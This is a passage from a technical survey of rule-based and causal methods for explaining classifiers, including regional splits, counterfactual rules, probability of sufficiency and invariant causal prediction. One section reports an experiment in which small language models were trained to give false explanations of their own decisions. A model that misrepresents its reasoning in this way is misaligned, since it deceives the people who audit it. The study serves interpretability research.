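| Importance with and without regard to correlations | Dependence | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave similar results. These are large reductions from few splits, but each row comes from a separate search, so one set of eight regions may not resolve all four disagreements. The GRANITE paper warns that smoothly varying effects may need many regions. One remedy is to split only to remove interactions among three or more features, and leave pairwise interactions in place. In a simulation where the model was X1 + 0.7X1X2 for X3 ≥ 0 and −X1 + 0.7X1X4 otherwise, this produced a single split at X3 = 0, and each region kept one pairwise interaction.

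### Scores and counterfactual rules

The software package Effector reports how much such a set of curves leaves out, and Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) describe three scores. Heterogeneity is how widely the individual curves spread around the average, importance is how much the output varies along the average curve, and explained variance is the share of the variance in the model's outputs that all the curves together reproduce.

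In one example, a neural network predicts hourly bike rentals, and the hour of the day has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96. Effector splits the hour curve by working day, then by temperature on non-working days and by year on working days, which lowers the heterogeneity to 55. The resulting curves have two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. The explanation reproduces 70.3% of the variance with one curve per feature and 90.2% with the accepted splits. Effector rejects a split of the working-day curve that would have added 5.5 percentage points by itself, because the hour split already accounts for the same interaction.

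Explained variance can't replace fidelity for a classifier. If many patients have risk scores close to the threshold, curves that reproduce nearly all the variance in the score may still put many of those patients on the wrong side.

*Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification* (Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues, 2025) presents RaMiCo, which produces rules directly. It takes pairs of records that the classifier puts in different classes and copies one feature value at a time from the second record into the first. If a single copied value changes the decision, RaMiCo records the change, and it averages similar changes into a rule such as "if age rises from about 30 to about 35, the class changes from 0 to 1". It draws pairs from near the decision boundary, from near the centre of each class, and at random. The rules depend on how the pairs are drawn.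 On census data, 73.1% of the rules from random pairs did not appear among the rules from pairs near the boundary.

Across five datasets and two kinds of classifier, RaMiCo had an average fidelity of 73.7%, compared with 70.15% for rules from a surrogate decision tree and 61.3% for LORE, an earlier counterfactual method. The ranking varied, and the surrogate tree led by 11 points on a dataset of car evaluations. Fidelity here is the share of records for which making a rule's prescribed changes alters the decision as predicted, which is a harder test than matching the classifier's existing decisions. But Gagliardi and colleagues measured fidelity on the training set, so it may overstate how well the rules work on new records.

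RaMiCo's rules also lack explicit boundaries. For the three-coin classifier, it could return "if X1 rises from 0 to 1, the decision changes from 0 to 1", which is true only when X3 = 0. To decide whether a rule applies to a new record, RaMiCo finds the most similar records among those that produced rules. A reader can't check this similarity as easily as a condition like "X3 = 0".

### What a causally chosen split adds and loses

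These methods all choose regions, or pairs of records, by how the classifier and the data behave, without using a causal graph. A big advantage is that GADGET can find the threshold at which the classifier's behaviour changes, which a causal graph of the world can't show.

A causal graph can show how to split the data so that dependent features become independent within each part. If age influences both fever and the choice of X-ray machine, and nothing else links them, then fever and the choice of machine are independent within each age group. Within a group, an analyst can vary one without creating unusual combinations, and explanations that differ only in how they treat the features' dependence will agree. GRANITE has to find such a split from the data, whereas the graph gives it in advance.

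The graph can also show which regions are likely to have rules that still hold when conditions change. Suppose a hospital takes all its portable X-rays in ward 7, which has no fixed machine. Splitting on the ward then simplifies the classifier exactly as much as splitting on the machine, even if the classifier never uses the ward. Once ward 7 gets a fixed machine, the rules found by splitting on the ward no longer work. GADGET can't distinguish the two splits on the old data, but an SCM with an arrow from ward to machine shows that the link depends on a hospital policy that could change.

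However, a causal shortlist may leave out the best split. Suppose a classifier outputs "pneumonia" for an X-ray from a portable machine if the patient has a fever, and for one from a fixed machine if the patient is over 65. This is the three-coin classifier with the machine as X3, so splitting on the machine leaves a one-feature rule in each part. But the shortlist for the two hospitals excluded the machine because it is a common effect. The shortlist allows splitting on age, but this gives longer rules: "fixed machine or fever" for patients over 65 and "portable machine and fever" for the rest.

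Such a split creates misleading associations, but they don't affect rules found by changing one input at a time and rerunning the classifier. An analyst who uses this method can reasonably split on the machine if that gives the simplest rules.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

Fitting a rule works poorly when the inputs are pixels, because a short rule about pixels would mean nothing to a reader. The alternative is to describe each image by concepts, such as hair colour, and use an SCM of those concepts to ask what would have happened if one had been different.

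The probability of sufficiency measures how often such a change would be enough to alter the decision. For a concept Z and a decision Ŷ that are both 0 or 1, it is

P(Ŷ_do(Z=1) = 1 | Z = 0, Ŷ = 0).

It is the probability that the decision would have been positive if an intervention had made the concept present, among cases where the concept is absent and the decision is negative. To calculate it for one case, the analyst works out which noise terms are compatible with what was observed, changes Z, recalculates everything downstream of Z with the same noise terms, and runs the classifier on the result. The figure for a group is the average over its cases.

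For the three-coin classifier with independent coins, three equally likely inputs have X1 = 0 and a decision of 0. Changing X1 to 1 changes the decision for the two with X3 = 0 but not for the one with X3 = 1, so the probability of sufficiency is 2/3. This probability is 1 within the part where X3 = 0, and 0 within the part where X3 = 1. Values close to 0 or 1 within a part are a sign that the split has separated cases that the classifier treats differently.

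Bjøru and colleagues applied this to a neural network that classifies photographs of celebrities, from the CelebA dataset, as young or old. They built an SCM of concepts such as grey hair and glasses, and used an image generator to alter the photographs. Among people classified as young, giving grey hair to those without it changed the decision to "old" with probability 0.318. The probability was 0.002 for adding glasses and 0.000 for removing makeup. Making the person old changed the decision with probability 0.972. In the SCM, this change also makes grey hair and glasses more likely.

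The figure for grey hair varied greatly between subgroups:

| People classified as young, without grey hair | Photographs | Probability that grey hair changes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Men with glasses | 43 | 0.814 |
| Men without glasses | 476 | 0.559 |
| Women with glasses | 15 | 0.400 |
| Women without glasses | 971 | 0.177 |

The difference between men and women is clear, but the 0.400 for women with glasses comes from only 6 photographs out of 15. Even within these subgroups, hair colour alone doesn't give a decision rule. Grey hair changes the decision for a little over half of the men without glasses, and the table doesn't show how these men differ from the rest.

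The SCM matters when one concept influences others. For a second classifier, which predicts whether people look attractive, Bjøru and colleagues considered young women without makeup whom it classified as unattractive. Adding makeup was sufficient to change the decision with probability 0.410 in an SCM where makeup affects the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and 0.353 in one where all concepts are independent. The graph and data don't determine the first SCM's equations exactly, but every compatible set gives a value between 0.401 and 0.442, so the choice of graph mattered more here than the choice of equations.

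A concept can push the classifier's score in one direction without changing many decisions. Bjøru and colleagues compared their figures with scores from TCAV, a method that counts how often moving the network's internal state towards a concept would raise the score for a class. For arched eyebrows and the class "attractive", the TCAV score was 0.995 among women, while the probability of sufficiency was only 0.034 among young women. They suggest that TCAV also picks up concepts correlated with arched eyebrows. The gap also arises because TCAV counts any increase in the score, however small.

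These figures depend on both the image generator and the classifier. The generated images of grey-haired faces were comparatively poor, which may have affected the classifier's decisions. The generator also represents age only as young or old, so changing another attribute may make someone near the boundary look younger or older. The causal graph is also open to dispute. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to help choose the direction of the arrows, and their graph for attractiveness includes an arrow from gender to smiling, which they accept only as shorthand for a longer social process.

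### Checking a rule on new inputs

To check a rule, an analyst runs the classifier on inputs that were not used to choose the rule and counts how often the rule and the classifier agree. This requires no labels, so the sample can be as large as is practical. If a rule agrees with the classifier on all of 300 random inputs from a part, the analyst can be 95% confident that it disagrees on no more than about 1% of that part.

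Comparing a rule's fidelity with that of the best constant rule helps to interpret it. If 90% of the decisions in a part are positive, a rule that always answers "yes" has a fidelity of 90%. It also helps to compare fidelity between parts, because overall fidelity can be high even when one part's rule is no better than a coin toss. If one part contains 95% of the patients and has a perfect rule, and the rule for the other part is right half the time, the overall fidelity is 97.5%.

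A rule's high fidelity applies only to inputs like those used to check it. Suppose two hospitals use the three-coin classifier. At the first, X1 always equals X2, and at the second, they are independent fair coins. The decision at the first hospital always equals both X1 and X2, so the rules "output X1" and "output X2" each have a fidelity of 100%. At the second, each has a fidelity of 75%, even though the classifier is the same. The full rule, "output X1 if X3 = 0 and X2 otherwise", has a fidelity of 100% at both hospitals, but someone who saw only the first would probably reject it as needlessly complicated.

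No number of additional patients from the first hospital would help, but two artificial inputs are enough. With X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, the classifier outputs 1 when X3 = 0, which rules out "output X2", and 0 when X3 = 1, which rules out "output X1". GADGET with partial dependence curves would find X3 even from the first hospital's data, because it flips X1 without flipping X2. This extrapolation makes the curves unreliable for describing typical patients, but it is useful here.

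Whether such inputs matter depends on why X1 and X2 are equal. If they are two records of the same measurement, they will never differ and either short rule works. If X2 equals X1 because of a hospital policy, the policy may change, and the short rules could then fail. The SCM represents this difference, which can't be determined from the first hospital's data.

The probability of sufficiency also differs between the hospitals. If X2 copies X1 at the first hospital, intervening to set X1 to 1 also sets X2 to 1, and the decision always changes from 0 to 1. The probability is therefore 1 there, compared with 2/3 at the second hospital. It depends on the process that generates the inputs as well as on the classifier.

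Artificial inputs need more caution with real classifiers, because a neural network will return a decision even for an impossible patient or a badly generated face, and that decision may be arbitrary. RaMiCo gives each rule a plausibility score based on how isolated its altered records are from the data. A simple alternative is to report fidelity separately on inputs from the part's support and on altered inputs, and to state which inputs the rule is meant to cover.

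### Recovering rules that are known in advance

Nobody knows the true rule for most classifiers, so fidelity is the only available check. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Pando* by choosing rules and training small language models to follow them. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of ten named fields, such as a car's colour or a film's release year. Some of the 720 models also learned to explain their decisions faithfully, some learned to give a false explanation that mentioned only irrelevant fields, and the rest received no training in explanation.

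For each model, an AI agent received ten random inputs with the model's decisions. In most conditions, it also received the output of one additional tool. The agent proposed a rule, and a second language model applied it to the other 90 inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions predicted correctly, averaged over all tree depths.

| Additional information | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | False explanations |
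|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients (how sensitive the output is to each field) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (each field's estimated contribution) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model explained itself faithfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, relevance patching helped by four or five points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which are meant to identify meaningful components inside the network, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching scores varied mainly with whether a field was part of the rule. Scores from several other tools varied more with which field was being scored than with whether the model used it.

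The results got much worse as the rules got longer. With one field, most agents predicted about 95% of decisions correctly. With four, they all scored between 57% and 61%. Always giving the more common answer could score up to 60%. This is partly because a tree that tests four fields has 16 endpoints, and ten inputs can't reach them all. Relevance patching still helped to identify the right fields at this depth, raising the F1 score (which penalises both missing and superfluous fields) from 34% to 57%. But predicting decisions also requires the right thresholds and combinations.

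This supports splitting, but only when the analyst has enough queries. Knowing the first field in a four-field tree leaves two three-field trees, which are easier to recover. But if the analyst still has only ten inputs, each smaller tree gets about five. Zhong and colleagues drew the inputs at random. An analyst who could choose them would do better by testing fields one at a time and concentrating on branches not yet visited.

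### One rule for the whole classifier

For some classifiers, the data may not need to be split. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for one compact rule that covers every input to a text classifier. J-Miner translates the network's internal states into vocabulary words, and each variable in the rule records whether a particular word appears in that translation, rather than in the text itself. In one example, "amazing" appeared in the translation for a message that contained "soooo" but not "amazing". J-Miner selects the words whose presence in the translation differs most between positive and negative decisions and combines them in a weighted sum or a short logical formula.

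On six yes-or-no tasks, a rule with one variable matched 76.7% of the classifier's decisions on average, and a rule with 16 variables matched 88.8%. Always giving the classifier's more common answer would have matched 50% to 57%, depending on the task. With 16 variables, the match rate ranged from 98.3% for spam messages to 75.0% for sarcasm. Splitting the spam data would therefore gain little, but the sarcasm classifier may well follow different rules for different kinds of text.

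J-Miner considers each variable's association with the decision separately, so it would miss a switch like X3 in the three-coin classifier. Such switches don't seem to have mattered much for the shortest rules. With two variables, J-Miner's average fidelity was 81.1%, and an exhaustive search over all pairs reached only 82.1%. That comparison doesn't rule out switches that involve three or more variables.

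A rule can also match a classifier because both are usually right. Gao and colleagues therefore looked at 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong. J-Miner's rules reproduced 66.2% of these mistakes, compared with 50.9% for rules based on the words in the text. But when Gao and colleagues kept the same variables and refitted the weights to the true labels, the rules still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes and had almost the same overall fidelity, 88.7%. So most of what the rules captured about the classifiers' errors came from the choice of variables rather than from fitting the weights to the classifiers' decisions.

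Gao and colleagues also tested whether the rules identify text that affects the classifier. They deleted the words that activated the most influential variable in a rule and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the predicted direction. The score moved in that direction 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words. This is better evidence than fidelity alone, although deleting words can change several variables at once.

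Finally, they trained a small separate model to predict the variables, which represent the classifier's internal states, from the text, so that the rules could run without the original classifier. When they also trained it to imitate the classifier's decisions, its average fidelity to those decisions rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but its F1 score for predicting the variables fell from 0.686 to 0.655.

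## What must be assumed before agreement between environments counts as evidence?

A relationship between some features and the label may be the same at every hospital because those features cause the label, because the hospitals barely differ, or because the test comparing them is too weak to detect a difference. Agreement is evidence about causes only if the label arises the same way at every hospital and the hospitals differ enough in other respects to expose features that aren't causes. Explaining a classifier's decisions requires fewer assumptions, because a frozen classifier works the same way everywhere, but only if the records contain everything the classifier uses.

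### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that, in an SCM, interventions on variables other than the label do not change the label's mechanism, so the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same. The paper's method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps.

1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in every environment.
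2. Report the features that belong to every set that passes.

In the hospital model, age affects pneumonia, and pneumonia affects both fever and the choice of X-ray machine. Suppose that at both hospitals 40% of patients over 65 and 10% of younger patients have pneumonia, and 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others have a fever. A third of patients are over 65 at the first hospital and two-thirds at the second. As before, the first hospital uses the portable machine for 90% of its pneumonia patients and 10% of the others, and the second uses it for everyone.

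| Set of features | Patients compared | Pneumonia, first hospital | Pneumonia, second hospital | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 20% | 30% | No |
| Age | Over 65 | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| Fever | With fever | 50% | 63% | No |
| Machine | Portable X-ray | 69% | 30% | No |
| Age, fever | Over 65, with fever | 73% | 73% | Yes |
| Age, machine | Over 65, portable X-ray | 86% | 40% | No |
| Fever, machine | With fever, portable X-ray | 90% | 63% | No |
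| All three | Over 65, with fever, portable X-ray | 96% | 73% | No |

For the two sets that pass, the figures also match for every other combination of values. Age is the only feature in both sets, so the method correctly reports age.

The sets of features the method tests include the set of the label's direct causes. When that set passes, any feature common to all the passing sets must be a direct cause. So if the test wrongly rejects the set of direct causes at most 5% of the time, the method will report a feature that isn't a direct cause at most 5% of the time, though it can miss some direct causes.

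The method often returns no features. With only one environment, the empty set always passes, so no feature belongs to every passing set. The same happens if both hospitals have the same age mix and therefore the same share of pneumonia.

Strongly correlated features can also leave the result empty. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, looked for the causes of countries' fertility rates, using continents as environments. Three sets of features passed: under-five mortality alone; infant mortality with imports and urban population; and infant mortality with education spending, exports and GDP per capita. No feature is in all three sets, so the result is empty. But each set contains either infant or under-five mortality, so if the assumptions hold, one can conclude with 90% confidence that at least one of the two is a direct cause.

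### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee requires that the environment has no direct effect on the label. If one hospital diagnosed pneumonia more readily than the other, the figures for patients over 65 would differ between the hospitals and age would fail the test. Peters and colleagues argue that such violations usually make the method miss causes and rarely make it report false ones. Hidden common causes of the label and the features usually have the same effect, because they leave no set of recorded features invariant.

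The label must not affect the environment either. Peters and colleagues show that an analyst with a single dataset can create environments by splitting it on any variable that the label doesn't influence, and the guarantee still holds. It no longer holds if the analyst splits on an effect of the label, such as fever. At the first hospital, 73% of patients over 65 with a fever have pneumonia, compared with 14% of those without. If the analyst treated patients with and without a fever as two environments, age would fail the test of agreement, even though age causes pneumonia in the same way in both.

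The test must also suit the data. In one example from Heinze-Deml and colleagues, X1 causes the label and X2 is an effect of both:

- X1 := E + noise
- Y := X1 + 0.5X1² + noise
- X2 := 0.5X1² − X1 + Y + noise

A test that assumes straight-line relationships rejects the correct set, X1 alone, because the true relationship is curved. It accepts X1 and X2 together because the curve happens to cancel when both are in the regression. The method therefore reports X2, an effect of the label, as a cause. More flexible tests make this error less likely, but Heinze-Deml and colleagues point out that no useful test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution.

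### Invariant risk minimization

Testing every set of features is impractical when the features are thousands of pixels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, propose learning a representation Φ, a transformation of the features, for which one classifier is optimal in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that

E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

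for every pair of environments e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is the search for an accurate predictor that meets this condition.

IRM's condition is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction because it compares averages instead of whole distributions. Suppose that Y is X1 plus noise, X2 is Y plus noise, and the noise in Y has a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Given X1, Y is more spread out in the second environment, so X1 fails the test in invariant causal prediction. But X1 satisfies IRM's condition because the best prediction from X1 is X1 itself in both environments. X2 fails both tests because the best prediction from it is 0.952 × X2 in one environment and 0.976 × X2 in the other.

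For a yes-or-no label, the two conditions are equivalent, because the average is the probability of "yes" and fixes the whole distribution. A more important gap for classification is between IRM's definition and the version that people can train, IRMv1, which minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

Φ is the whole predictor, Rᵉ is its error in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is positive only if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would reduce the error in some environment. A predictor that always outputs 0 therefore incurs no penalty, even if the average label differs between environments, and only the error term counts against it. Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other predictors that aren't invariant can also avoid the penalty.

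### Which sets are invariant?

The guarantee of invariant causal prediction concerns the features that all passing sets share. Patel describes the passing sets themselves, under three assumptions:

- **Modularity.** No environment changes the label's mechanism.
- **Descendant activation.** For every set that contains a descendant of the label (a direct or indirect effect), at least two environments give different distributions of the label.
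- **Parent activation.** The same is true for every set that omits a direct cause.

The invariant sets are then exactly those that contain all the label's direct causes and none of its descendants. Agreement alone doesn't single out the direct causes, because they are only the smallest invariant set. For example, age passes by itself and still passes with the patient's blood group added, provided that blood group is neither a cause nor an effect of pneumonia.

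The hospital table shows what happens when only descendant activation fails. Pneumonia causes fever in the same way at both hospitals, so the set containing age and fever passes. It would fail if the second hospital used a less sensitive thermometer. The method still correctly returns age. Parent activation, as Patel states it, already excludes every set that lacks a direct cause, so it alone is enough to make the direct causes the smallest invariant set. Descendant activation matters to someone who wants to assume that every passing set is free of effects. Patel's simulations always change the mechanisms of the label's effects, so they don't test this failure.

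Parent activation fails if the hospitals have the same age mix, but it can also fail when the causes do change. In an example from Peters and colleagues, Y is X2 + X3 plus noise, and X3 is −X2 plus noise. One environment has no intervention, another sets X2 to 0, and a third sets X3 to 0. If the noise terms of X2 and X3 have the same distribution, then X2 + X3 has that distribution in all three environments. The label's distribution doesn't change either, so the empty set passes and the method identifies no causes. If the label's mechanism levels off, a large shift in one cause can also keep shifts in the others from affecting the label.

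Patel simulated this failure with 1,000 features, four of them direct causes. When every environment except the baseline changed all four causes, the features common to all passing sets had an average overlap of 0.41 with the true causes, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap fell to 0.15 when each cause changed in only one environment, and to 0.03 when none changed. In that last case the method returned almost no features, which is better than returning the wrong ones.

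### Common support and false alarms

Environments can be compared only on inputs that occur in both. If the first hospital used only the fixed machine and the second only the portable one, a test that treats a lack of disagreement as agreement would accept the machine type. Age alone and machine type alone would then both pass, and because these two sets share no feature, the method would report nothing.

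Partial overlap also causes problems. Patel compared several tests by applying them to the true set of direct causes. This set is invariant by construction, so every rejection is a false positive, and a valid test at the 0.05 level should reject it at most 5% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often each test correctly rejected a set containing the direct causes and one descendant.

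| Test | False positives, linear mechanism | False positives, mechanism that levels off | Descendant detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare records with similar predicted labels | 0.493 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
| Generalised covariance measure | 1.000 | 0.973 | 1.000 |
| Flexible model, no grouping of records | 0.060 | 0.160 | 0.860 |
| Flexible model, compare records with similar features | 0.067 | 0.087 | 0.280 |

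The test in the top row goes wrong because it compares records that have the same predicted label but can have very different features. The generalised covariance measure predicts both the label and the environment from the features and checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It becomes unreliable when environments differ so much that the environment can be predicted almost perfectly from the features. The regression's settings seem to explain much of this problem, since weakening the regularisation cut the false-positive rate from 1.000 to 0.133. Patel, however, attributes the problem to the lack of overlap between environments and not to the settings.

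Patel chose the test in the bottom row, which has far fewer false positives but usually misses an added descendant. Large differences between environments make agreement more informative but leave fewer comparable records for testing it.

False positives matter because the method's guarantee depends on the true causes passing. In the simulations with 1,000 features, the features common to all passing sets included an average of 0.38 non-causes per run with 1,000 samples and none with 2,000. The original linear version of invariant causal prediction also included none with 2,000 samples, and its overlap with the true causes was higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.41. A linear version of IRMv1 selected four features per run, none of them causes. Each result comes from only eight runs.

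A smaller simulation with eight features supports the theorem more directly. The set of direct causes always passed, and so did at least 92% of the sets that added one non-descendant feature to it. But for the direct causes to be the smallest passing set, the test must also reject every smaller set. The test did so in three of eight models with 500 samples, six with 1,000 and seven with 2,000.

### Turning agreement into a readable rule

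Invariant causal prediction returns a list of features but no rule for using them. In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) build the rule one condition at a time and test for agreement as they build it. They assume that the label is a conjunction, such as "over 65 and a smoker", with some random errors. The method also works for conditions joined by "or".

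1. For each candidate condition, look at the records that don't meet it. If the share of positive labels among them differs between environments, discard the candidate.
2. Of the remaining candidates, add the one that best excludes negative records without excluding positive ones.
3. Look at the records that meet every condition so far. If the share of positive labels no longer differs between environments, stop. Otherwise, repeat the procedure on these records.

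The finished rule divides the data into parts. Records that meet all the conditions form one part, and the rest are grouped by the first condition they fail. Godon and colleagues prove that if the label is the same across environments within every part, the rule uses all the label's direct causes and none of its effects. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that associations don't cancel. An optional last step removes irrelevant features.

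In the simulation, the label is 1 when two features, P and Q, are both 1, and 0 otherwise, except that it flips 5% of the time. P is 1 in 10% of records in the first environment and 50% in the second, while Q is 1 in 50% of records in the first and 30% in the second. Among records with P = 0, the label is 1 5% of the time in both environments, so the method can add "P = 1". Among records with P = 1, the label is 1 50% of the time in the first environment and 32% in the second, so the method continues. After it adds "Q = 1", the rate is 95% in both environments, and the method stops. The method rejects an irrelevant coin flip at step 1, because among records where the coin flip is 0, the label is 1 9.5% of the time in the first environment and 18.5% in the second.

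The data also contained a variable caused by the label, which matched the label more often than the correct rule did. Godon and colleagues modified the set covering machine, a greedy rule learner. The original version and ordinary decision trees relied on features other than P and Q in all 100 runs. The modified version used only P and Q in 96 to 99 runs with up to seven irrelevant features, and in 94 runs with 200. Nonlinear invariant causal prediction did as well with up to five irrelevant features, but succeeded in only nine runs with six and none with seven. It has to test every set of features, and the tests lose power as the sets grow.

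Godon and colleagues also used six real datasets with lists of known causes. With rules of up to ten conditions, the new method chose more known causes than the unmodified learner on four datasets and about as many on a fifth. Godon and colleagues describe the unmodified learner as slightly more accurate, but some of the differences were large. With the new method, the error rate rose from 7% to 11% for predicting whether students would solve a problem and from 38% to 46% for predicting hospital readmission. The label in these datasets is also unlikely to be a true conjunction.

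### Replacing the label with the decision

The reasoning so far concerns the causes of the label. To study a classifier, one can run the same search with the decision Ŷ = f(X) in place of the label, which makes the assumptions easier to meet. Modularity holds if all the hospitals use the same version of the classifier, preprocessing and threshold, because the mechanism is then f everywhere. The direct causes are the inputs that f uses. As noted earlier, hidden common causes are not a concern if the classifier is deterministic and the records contain every input. The decision has no descendants among the features if the analyst leaves out later events such as treatment.

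Suppose both hospitals use the crude classifier that outputs "pneumonia" for every portable X-ray. It diagnoses pneumonia in 26% of patients at the first hospital and in all patients at the second. Every set that includes the machine passes, because the machine determines the decision, and every other set fails. The search therefore correctly returns the machine as the cause of the decision, while the search for causes of pneumonia correctly returned age from the same records.

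The machine passes the test of agreement between hospitals even though it is a spurious feature. When the outcome is the classifier's decision, agreement shows which features the classifier uses, but it is not evidence that they are the right ones.

Parent activation can still fail. In the three-coin classifier, X3 determines whether the output is X1 or X2. If X3 equals 1 for 10% of patients at one hospital and 90% at the other, as in the earlier example, half the decisions are still positive at each hospital. The empty set therefore passes and the search returns no inputs, although the classifier uses all three.

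Running the classifier is much more direct. With (X1, X2, X3) = (1, 0, 0), it outputs 1. Changing X1 to 0 gives 0, so it uses X1. Changing X3 to 1 instead also gives 0, so it uses X3. Keeping X3 at 1 and changing X2 to 1 gives 1, so it uses X2. These four queries require no assumption about how the hospitals differ. A classifier with hundreds of inputs needs more queries, but every change in output still proves that the classifier uses the altered input.

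If the classifier can't be queried, for instance because a vendor supplies only a log of past decisions, one can compare records within a single hospital. When a deterministic classifier gives different decisions to two patients who match on some set of inputs, that set must be missing an input the classifier uses. In the three-coin example, patients with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 get different decisions, so X1 and X2 can't be the whole explanation. Comparing records within a hospital also rules out the empty set, which the comparison between hospitals accepted. But logs can't distinguish between inputs that always vary together, as X1 and X2 did in the earlier two-hospital example.

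The log must also contain every input. Suppose it omits X3, and patients with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0 get a positive decision 90% of the time at one hospital and 10% at the other. The classifier then appears to work differently at the two hospitals, although only the distribution of X3 differs.

### Explaining decisions with concepts

Missing inputs are a particular problem when an explanation describes images by concepts. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) note in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* that an image and the classifier's decision have no hidden common cause, because the pixels completely determine the decision. But a list of concepts, such as "fluid around the lung", rarely includes everything in the image that affects the classifier. A missing concept can influence both a listed concept and the decision, making the listed concept look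 relevant.

They use an existing algorithm called FCI, which tests many conditional independences and draws a graph that allows for hidden common causes. It needs only the concepts and the decisions, so an auditor doesn't need access to the classifier. The only causal knowledge that Sani and colleagues supply is that a decision cannot change what is in the image. The possible links between a concept Z and the decision are:

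| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | The concept causes the decision |
| Z ↔ Ŷ | They share a hidden common cause, and the concept does not cause the decision |
| Z ∘→ Ŷ | The concept causes the decision, they share a hidden common cause, or both |
| No link | They are independent, at least once some of the other concepts are held fixed |

Sani and colleagues tested this on simulated images of circles, triangles, and horizontal and vertical bars. Horizontal bars and circles each made triangles more likely. The classifier used only the two kinds of bar, so triangles were associated with its decision without affecting it. The analyst's list left out horizontal bars, but FCI correctly linked triangles to the decision by a hidden common cause and marked vertical bars as a possible cause.

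Circles make this conclusion possible because they affect triangles but are independent of the decision. If triangles caused the decision, circles would normally be associated with it too. Triangles must therefore be a common effect of circles and something else related to the decision. The analyst can also tell from the link that the list is missing a concept. Without a feature like circles, FCI might have been unable to rule out triangles as a cause.

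Sani and colleagues also examined a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 239 images and seven findings from radiologists' reports. Across 100 resampled versions of the data, the findings most consistently identified as possible causes of the network's decision were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung. Masses and nodules were mostly not linked to the decision. Sani and colleagues find this reassuring because the three findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia. However, they chose only images with no reported findings as the examples without pneumonia, so every finding in the data comes from a pneumonia patient. That makes it hard to tell whether the network responds to a particular finding or to some other sign of pneumonia.

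FCI also assumes that associations don't cancel, so it would miss X3 in the three-coin example, where X3 alone is independent of the decision. An analyst who can query the classifier, or generate altered images as Bjøru and colleagues did, can avoid this problem.

Comparing hospitals is also harder with concepts, because the path from a concept to the decision includes the process that produces the image. If one hospital's scanner shows fluid less clearly, the same fluid may lead to a positive decision less often there, even though the classifier is the same. The decision's mechanism is guaranteed to be the same across hospitals only when the features are the classifier's actual inputs. With concepts, the analyst must also assume that every hospital's imaging process turns them into pixels the same way.

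## Does comparing environments show which features a trained classifier relies on?

Comparing environments shows which features are distributed differently between them. To find out whether a trained classifier relies on those features, an analyst has to change them and see how its output changes. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio (NSR), a method from 2026, combines both steps in one score, but for linear models that score doesn't depend on how much the model uses a feature.

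### How the score works

Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, use NSR to sort a trained model's features into causal ones, which directly drive the outcome, and spurious ones. The method needs no causal graph and no retraining, only the model and data from at least three environments, one of which serves as the reference. For each feature j, the procedure is:

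1. Take a record from another environment e and replace its value of j with one drawn at random from the reference environment. Leave the other features as they are.
2. Run the model on the original and altered records, and take the absolute difference between the outputs.
3. Average this difference over many records and draws. The result, S_j(e), is the model's average sensitivity to j in environment e.
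4. Repeat for every environment except the reference, and calculate NSR_j = (variance of S_j(e) over e) / (mean of S_j(e) over e)².

This ratio is the squared coefficient of variation. It is zero if the model is equally sensitive to the feature everywhere, which Vlontzos and colleagues take to mean that the feature is causal.

They justify this with a linear SCM in which X_C stands for the causal features and X_S for the spurious ones:

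- X_C := a draw from a normal distribution that is the same in every environment
- X_S := Γ·X_C + β_e + noise
- Y := w·X_C + noise

The spurious features depend on the causal ones through the matrix Γ, so they are correlated with the outcome. The number β_e differs between environments and shifts all the spurious features by the same amount, as a badly calibrated instrument might.

Vlontzos and colleagues prove that, in this SCM, NSR is zero for every causal feature and positive for every spurious one. The proof assumes that the model is linear with a non-zero weight on each feature, and that the distances |β_e − β_ref| between the reference and the other environments are not all equal.

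The proof is short. Replacing x_j with x′_j changes a linear model's output by w_j(x′_j − x_j), so S_j(e) is |w_j| times δ_j(e), the average distance between a random value of the feature in e and one in the reference environment. The weight appears in both the variance and the squared mean, and cancels. For a causal feature, δ_j(e) is the same in every environment. For a spurious feature with standard deviation σ, in an environment at distance a from the reference, it is

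δ = (2σ/√π) · exp(−a²/4σ²) + a · erf(a/2σ),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. This distance increases with a.

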